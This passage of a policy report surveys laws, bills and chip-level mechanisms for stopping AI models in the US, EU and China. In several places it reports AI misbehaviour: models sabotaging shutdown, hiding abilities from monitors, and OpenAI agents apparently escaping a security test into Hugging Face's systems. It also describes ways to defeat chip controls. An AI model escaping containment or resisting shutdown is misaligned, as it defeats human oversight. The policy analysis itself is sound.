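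British MPs pressed Microsoft harder in February 2026, a few weeks after Trump had threatened allies with tariffs over Greenland. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked what would stop the White House from suspending cloud services next. Milward answered that technology is one of America's greatest exports and that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. This is a good reason to believe Microsoft wants to keep serving Britain, but the company's wishes may not decide the matter. Charlie Maynard, another MP, pointed out that the US government has a "much bigger stick" to use on Microsoft than anyone else does.

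Milward also described several safeguards, which protect against different dangers:

- Microsoft is building more data centres in Britain. They add local capacity, but their owner is still subject to US law. Of the roughly 10,000 AI services on Azure, only 1,800 were available from within the UK.
- A product called Azure Local can run certain kinds of work while disconnected from Microsoft "over a period of time". It could keep a department going through a short dispute. Milward did not specify how long it would last.
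- Customers can add their own encryption. This stops outsiders from reading the data but does not keep the service running.
- Microsoft's contracts commit it to support government customers, and it is willing to defend them in US courts. Even a successful lawsuit can take months, as Anthropic's did.

Hosting data locally protects a government better against third countries than against the supplier's home country. Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel so that foreign regulators could not reach government data there. Microsoft had no such arrangement, and Globes reported that the company feared legal trouble in Europe over the ministry's use of its servers. But American law enforcement can compel US cloud companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so moving the servers does not remove the US government's influence over an American host.

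Choosing a supplier from another country reduces that influence but doesn't end it. Opinio Juris warned that the sanctions on the ICC also put non-American companies at risk if they dealt with the court, and Khan lost access to his bank accounts in Britain as well as his email. European regulators have powers over AI companies, but the power to stop a model doesn't help a government keep one running.

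A government is best protected if it runs an openly published model on its own computers, where no developer or foreign government can shut it off. It would have to pay for the machines and the engineers, and accept a somewhat weaker model. Renting the machines from an American cloud company would save money, but the company or the US government could then cut off access.

Milward argued that Britain would gain more from adopting AI quickly than from copying expensive infrastructure and models. His employer profits if governments agree, but few countries could afford to match the leading American developers. Dan Aldridge, a Labour MP on the committee, conceded that Britain had "missed the boat on proprietary sovereign AI". A country that relies on open-weight models instead still needs foreign developers to keep releasing new ones. It also needs advanced chips, which the US government can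 withhold through export controls.

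## Laws that let a government stop a model

When the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it relied on export rules because Congress had passed no law for stopping an AI model. California's legislature had tried to write such a law in 2024. Congress is considering several bills, and the European Union and China already have laws that let officials take a model off the market. These laws and bills differ on who may order a stop, what that person must show, when a court can review the order, and whether the developer must be able to carry it out.

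### California's "full shutdown" duty

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from starting to train a covered model unless they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant halting the training run, the finished model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to write down when they would order a shutdown, and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

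The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have put a similar duty on the owners of large data centres, requiring them to be able to cut off the computers a customer was using to train or run such a model. The host could then have stopped a model even if its developer had lost control of it or refused to act.

To stop a model, the attorney general would have had to sue the developer for breaking the law and ask a judge for an injunction, because no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

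The shutdown duty alarmed people who build on openly published models. An early draft referred to all copies and derivatives of a model and didn't clearly limit the duty to those the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights could not have shut down copies that others had downloaded. In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might later delete. By then Wiener had already limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, so this objection no longer applied to the text.

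His amendment made it possible to comply with the duty but left a large gap. A developer could have published a dangerous model, shut down only its own copy when trouble started, and fully met its obligation while thousands of other copies kept running. The duty would not have covered stolen copies either.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

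### State laws that require disclosure

Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* explained. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Anthropic endorsed the bill, noting that it would formalise what the company and several of its rivals already did. The company would have preferred a federal law but expected AI to advance before one passed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

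New York and Illinois followed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, a feature these state laws share with rules abroad.

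California's SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model, and it leaves out the shutdown duty in SB 1047. It is enforced through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The New York and Illinois laws also appear to lack a halt power, which fits Perez's finding that no American legal instrument written for AI gives officials that power. New York's legislature came closest in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York law that takes effect in January instead follows California's approach of requiring disclosure.

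A state that receives an alarming report under these laws can therefore publicise it, investigate or warn federal officials, but to stop the model it would have to persuade a judge under some other law. By October 2026 eight states were trying this by suing OpenAI. They had asked for an injunction against any further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. They also wanted to bar it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, until the company could ensure that those models shared human values. If a judge granted all this, states would have a more powerful off-switch than anything in SB 1047, which covered one developer's duties over one model at a time. But judges are usually reluctant to impose such a broad order before a trial, and OpenAI could argue that nobody can meet the second condition.

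### Three proposals in Washington

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two rival bills on 23 July 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three more sponsors, two of them Republicans. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In October, Politico published a third text, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices.

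| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who orders the stop | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What that person needs | An imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already happened | A foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk |
| When a court can review it | After a final order, which may take 45 days | As soon as the secretary issues the order | Before the stop takes effect |
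| Must the developer keep a working off-switch? | The emergency power includes no such duty | Yes | Anthropic wants states to keep a role in regulating this |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The secretary could act before any damage occurs if the risk is "foreseeable and material" and is present or impending.

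The secretary could issue a narrow order that blocks particular users, purposes or means of access, or that allows a model to run only with certain safeguards. Commerce could have told Anthropic to stop Fable 5 from handling one type of programming request and left the rest of the service running.

The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Before issuing it, the secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing inside the department, where the secretary must hand over the evidence and prove that it supports the order. A decision is due within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most,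 unless the secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the secretary makes a new finding on the current facts.

Until there is a final order, a judge can hear only a claim that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so a shutdown of the same length could begin and end without a judge reviewing the evidence. After a final order, the court could set it aside only if it were arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the model would stay off during the review unless the judge decided otherwise.

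In other ways the bill would have treated Anthropic much better than Lutnick's letter did. An order under the bill would have to describe the danger, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have to receive a copy within three days. In June, Anthropic had to guess which jailbreak report had led to Lutnick's letter.

FRONTIER would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any order that bypassed it. The rule looks like a direct response to the June shutdown, but a future secretary might avoid it by citing the risk from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, instead of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and arguing that export law still applied. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

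The bill barely affects government use, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. If the Pentagon used a model in a dangerous but legal way, the commerce secretary could not cite that danger to stop it.

An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. That presumably includes a cloud company that keeps serving the model after learning of the order. It probably doesn't include someone who downloaded published weights months earlier and has no dealings with the developer.

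FRONTIER's emergency power relies on penalties instead of a duty to build a shutdown mechanism in advance. A violation can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to 10 years in prison. These penalties give developers a strong incentive to comply if they can, but do little when a developer has lost control of its model.

### Who would tell the secretary

The FRONTIER Act gives independent evaluators much of the work of noticing dangers in time for the commerce secretary to act. A new under secretary for AI security would license the evaluators after checking their methods and their independence from the industry. They would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

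Smaller frontier developers would face lighter checks. Policy Gradients explains that an unlicensed auditor could certify that a large developer follows its own safety framework, but only the very largest developers would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. A developer just below the limit might have an equally dangerous model, though the secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

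The under secretary could revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give evaluators a reason to report problems even though developers pay them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent evaluation, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would let the government set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and order extra assessments. But the government could stop a model only when a catastrophe was imminent, when officials would have the least time to check whether they were right.

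### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill comes closest to reviving SB 1047. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and to cut off a single account or pattern of use (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and would then have to verify that the company had complied. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

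Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary could act only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, far below FRONTIER's limits. Other kinds require no damage, such as a model that sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities from a monitor or pursues a goal nobody intended in a "loss-of-control scenario". But if evaluators found that a model could help design a biological weapon before anyone had used it for that, the secretary would have no incident to act on. FRONTIER covers that case better, while the Kill Switch Act would allow an earlier response to a model that had begun to misbehave in small ways.

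The bill doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption makes sense when researchers provoke a model into resisting shutdown in a laboratory test. It makes less sense for an accident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Officials could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

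A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, but the request would not pause it. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

The duty applies to companies that operate a system, offer it to others through a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would not apply to a developer that only published its model's weights, but it might apply to a cloud company that hosts a model it did not train. This puts the duty on whoever can physically stop the model, but does nothing about downloaded copies.

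The bill could also create a conflict with the Pentagon. It requires covered developers to be able to stop "inference", the process a model uses to produce answers. If Homeland Security's rules covered copies of Claude on closed military networks, Anthropic would have to build the remote off-switch that the Pentagon had accused it of having. Homeland Security could avoid this by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls, as Wiener did in California.

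### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that called on Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). Its draft bill would require the Commerce Department to first convince the federal district court in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to CNA, that risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

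The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected safety advocates' reactions, many of them hostile, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected most to the burden of proof. By his account, the department would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension might do to the developer, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model on. Calvin thought this might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it already is.

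He was equally angry that the draft would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. If it had been in force, the eight states suing OpenAI might have been unable to obtain the injunction they wanted. FRONTIER would also override state rules on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office has said that it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But FRONTIER would not override generally applicable state laws, so a state could probably still ask its own courts for an ordinary injunction.

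The draft's rules for evaluators also drew criticism. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Since the government would depend on these evaluators to discover an imminent risk, a weak audit could mean that Commerce never went to court.

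Bullock also gave the best defence of the weaker shutdown power, arguing that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency orders more easily than almost anything else in the bill. Anthropic had more reason than most to worry about this after the Pentagon's designation and the June order. The journalist Kelsey Piper read the draft more critically, as evidence that Anthropic fears an executive branch that could stop it at a moment's notice, even though the company admits that its own work is extremely dangerous.

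David Sacks, by contrast, objected that the draft's lower threshold for a frontier model would burden much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to Constantin. Anthropic's June framework applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in FRONTIER.

### Anthropic's reply

Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft was a discussion text that did not contain everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state law to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. It would also work on rules to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

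Cimino defended the court's role in blocking a model. Anthropic wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse. He accepted that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He added that the draft let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, and left export controls and other national security powers in place.

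That last point weakens the draft's protection against abuse. The draft forbids every other department to suspend a model, but Commerce runs export controls, and a secretary who could not persuade a judge could apparently still send another letter like the one in June. FRONTIER is at least meant to prevent this.

Mowshowitz replied that a government facing a possible loss of control has to take the model down first and argue about it afterwards. He pointed out that officials had already done this with Fable 5, but had improvised and damaged relations with allies. He preferred a formal procedure that allows a quick challenge in court. American courts can issue a temporary order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, so involving a judge need not be slow. The draft's more serious problem is how much the government would have to prove in those hours about a model it may barely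 have examined.

The critics also thought Anthropic had learned too little from the summer's accidents. Its June framework counted a loss of control as a critical incident only if it caused death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. Cimino said the October draft required a report whenever a model broke containment and reached outside systems, which would cover such a case. FRONTIER counts any loss of control of a frontier model. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, complained that the draft was weaker in places than existing state laws. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override those laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

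### What Congress might pass

In September, senators negotiating their own version discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan also included a power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the three House and company texts require the government to show that a model is dangerous or that something has already gone wrong.

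More than a dozen advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, in a letter published by ARI (2026), asking for standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In October, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

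Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on FRONTIER in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still treated binding rules as work for the next Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Cruz said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Trump, however, prefers that the industry police itself.

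In the meantime, developers face the administration's unpublished review framework, which Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The framework leaves all four questions about a stop to the officials who run it.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission the kind of power that the American bills would give the commerce secretary. Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also applies to customers who already have the model. The Commission can demand documents and test the model through an online connection or with access to the source code.

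Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is not known to have withdrawn or recalled a model. The Act encourages the Commission to discuss a problem with the developer first, and the Commission may then make the developer's promises binding.

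The law is vague about what evidence the Commission needs. To demand that a developer reduce a risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU market. For a withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires any such measure to be proportionate, so the Commission could hardly recall a model over a missing document, but it would not have to predict 50 deaths or an imminent disaster.

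The Commission normally gives the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it makes a decision, though it can shorten this in an emergency. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the judges suspend it at the developer's request. A developer can therefore go to court sooner than it could under FRONTIER, which would make it wait for a second order.

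A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act includes no prison sentence, and it doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to maintain a shutdown mechanism. Its stop-button rule applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A developer could easily recall a hosted model in Europe by closing European accounts. If the weights had been published, it could only stop distributing them and ask users to delete their copies.

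The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a special version like Claude Gov. The Act would still cover a model that an army also uses as a commercial product, but the Commission could not forbid the military use. If the Commission withdrew such a model, an army with its own copy could keep using it.

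### China's registration rules

American and European law generally lets a developer release a model first and lets officials stop it later, while China checks many services before release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a registration, but it works much like a licence because the provider can't lawfully offer the service to the public without it. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported 302 registered services at the end of 2024.

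After launch, the regulator can also order a provider to suspend its service if the provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies block access to it from inside China. Officials do not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and the measures provide no special route to a court.

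When providers find illegal content, they must stop the model from generating it, retrain or adjust the model, and report the matter. They must also restrict or cut off users who use the service to break the law. The rules mostly cover what a model tells the public, including content that threatens the state's authority. They exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory could run a dangerous model internally without registering it under these rules. FRONTIER's emergency orders would also cover an American developer's internal use.

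## Proposals to put the switch in the chips

No law can recall a downloaded model, but every copy needs processors, and large models need specialised chips that only a few companies make. Some researchers therefore want to build an off-switch into these chips. It would work on any model, whoever held the weights.

The best-known proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from working without a current "operating licence", a digital file that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Unlike an export licence, the operating licence would act on the hardware itself.

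### How an operating licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that manufacturers could add by updating the firmware, the basic software that runs a chip:

1. The chip's owner applies to a regulator and gives the chip's identity number.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing that identity number, a licence number and an allowance of use. It signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator holds.
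3. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature against a matching public key in its firmware. The public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. The chip also checks that the licence has its own identity number and that nobody has used the licence before.
4. The chip records the licence as used and starts work, subtracting from the allowance as it goes.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

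Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work, so a licence runs out with use rather than on a fixed date. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that a chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping. That would do less damage if the regulator had made a mistake, but it could let a dangerous model keep running.

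Under a licensing scheme, the chip stops when it receives no new licence, so the regulator never sends an "off" command. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that such a command could not reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. Licensing can also work on a closed network if staff send out a list of chip identity numbers and carry the licences back in.

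The drawback is that a regulator wanting to stop a model would have to wait for the current licences to run out, and a week is far too long if an agent is attacking a power grid. Owners might also have saved up unused licences. Petrie suggests requiring them to prove they have used their old licences before they get more. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but leave less time to fix a broken connection to the regulator.

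### Who would hold the signing key

CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator issue licences. Petrie prefers a regulator, because a manufacturer might approve a questionable customer to avoid the bad publicity of refusing. But the manufacturer would still hold the key that chips use to recognise genuine firmware. Anyone with that key could install firmware that skips the licence check, so the regulator would depend on the manufacturer's honesty and security.

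Anyone who stole the regulator's key could write unlimited licences. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage. If the regulator withheld its signature, the chips would stop as their allowances ran out. It could refuse to sign for one owner whose chips had gone missing, or for all owners if researchers discovered a dangerous capability.

If the regulator lost the only copy of its key, every chip would eventually stop. In Petrie's firmware version, the manufacturer could presumably install a new public key through an update. In his later design, the public key is part of the circuit, so the chips would never work again. He therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

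Several parties could also share the power to sign. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies, and Petrie suggests requiring signatures from perhaps two-thirds of a group of regulators. If six of nine countries had to sign each licence, a thief would need six keys. Any four countries could stop the chips by refusing to sign, and losing four keys would also stop them. Requiring all nine signatures would make theft harder still, but any one country could then shut down everybody's chips.

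### Location verification

Location verification reports where a chip is but does not shut it down. It is mainly meant to catch smugglers. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, has called the known diversion of its chips insignificant.

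In the usual method, a "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with its own private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but O'Gara and colleagues note that a regulator could assume the worst about a chip that answers slowly. Copying the chip's private key is a more serious attack, because a second chip could then answer from the approved address while the original worked somewhere else.

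A regulator could combine the two methods by refusing to renew the licence of a chip that was found in the wrong country. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, originally planned something similar. Reuters reported in 2025 that his bill would require regulators to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

### The Chip Security Act

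Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate. The bill provides only for tracking. The August 2025 text, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would give the commerce secretary a year to require that advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification before a company exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The rule would not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

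The mechanism might not be in the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also allowed on-site audits, or certification by an American company that it still controlled its chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (November 2026) described similar options.

A House committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In July its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's defence authorisation bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Support for the measure grew in November after reports about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US investigation over suspected smuggling to China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated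 him 11 days later, according to Lau and colleagues.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final defence package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his was the last approval the negotiators needed and that the text had changed little, but Congress still had to pass the package. Foster plans a stricter bill next year, which would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before it connects.

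### Nvidia's objections and the H20 dispute

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for China to comply with American export rules. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said, citing unnamed American AI experts, that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips.

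Nvidia denied the accusation. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It pointed out that people use the chips in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. A hidden disabling function in such machines could kill people if an attacker found it.

CNAS's proposal avoids part of this danger. It is mainly for data-centre chips, and the owner would know about the licence. An attacker could not forge an "off" command, because the proposal doesn't include one. But an attacker who disabled the licensing office for long enough could stop far more machines than by hacking them one at a time. Petrie also accepts that a flaw in the switch could block legitimate users.

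Supporters point out that people already trust some locks inside chips. CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, which prevents unauthorised software from running on iPhones and helps deter theft. The comparison is imperfect because Apple's lock protects the phone's owner, whereas an operating licence limits what the chip's owner can do. A Chinese buyer has good reason to dislike a lock controlled by the US government, even if it is perfectly secure.

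Critics think foreign customers will buy elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. He notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those shipments show that China has an alternative, but not how many customers tracking would drive away, because American export controls already keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

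The industry's claim that tracking may not work is weaker. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replied to the industry that working prototypes already existed on Nvidia's H100 chips.

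Nvidia has since put a version into use. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

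### What exists and what is still on paper

| Mechanism | State in late 2026 | Can it stop a chip? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location software | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips | No |
| Commercial licences such as Intel On Demand | In use | Only the extra functions a customer pays to unlock |
| Operating licence in firmware | Published design | Yes, unless the owner defeats the check |
| Thousands of switches built into the circuits | Published design | Yes, and much harder to defeat |

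Manufacturers already sell many of the necessary parts. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 can reject altered or outdated firmware, which is most of what Petrie's first design needs. The H100 also counts its own operations, but Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia designed those counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. Ansari's April 2026 review found that secure on-chip metering still had no working prototype.

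Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware licence could be ready within a year. He conceded that someone with expensive equipment might defeat it by altering the hardware. His 2025 design would make this much harder by scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block has to receive authorisation before it performs some essential operation, and an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the surrounding circuits. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

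Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and another four years to spread it widely enough. If they began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Meanwhile, companies keep installing chips without the feature. Petrie cites research showing that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. At that rate, four years after all new chips began to include a switch, older chips would provide about 4% of the total computing power. But that 4% would include nearly every AI chip in use before the change, and those chips could still run any model they run now. A firmware update could add the switch to some of them. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, which would give cloud companies a reason to install it but would be unlikely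 to persuade smugglers.

### Who would gain control

Operating licences would move power from developers to whoever issues the licences. The regulator would deal with the owner of the chips, usually a cloud company or a government, and could stop a model without asking its developer. Anthropic could not have used such licences to enforce its ban on mass surveillance, because it would not have controlled them.

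The switch would also stop everything running on a chip. If the Commerce Department had used the switch to stop Fable 5 in June 2026, the department might also have shut down Anthropic's other models and unrelated work on the same computers. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) suggests requiring licences only for computations above a certain size, which would spare small users but would not distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Petrie suggests that licences could permit only particular weights or approved tasks, but leaves this to future research.

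O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much control over chips could abuse that power. Foreign governments would be especially vulnerable to such abuse if Washington alone controlled the switch. Even a country that ran an open model on its own computers would need American permission to keep them running. Sharing control would give allies some protection, but the United States would then have to either let other countries help decide whether its own chips could run or exempt itself from the system it was asking them to accept.

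## Incidents in which a developer had to stop its own models

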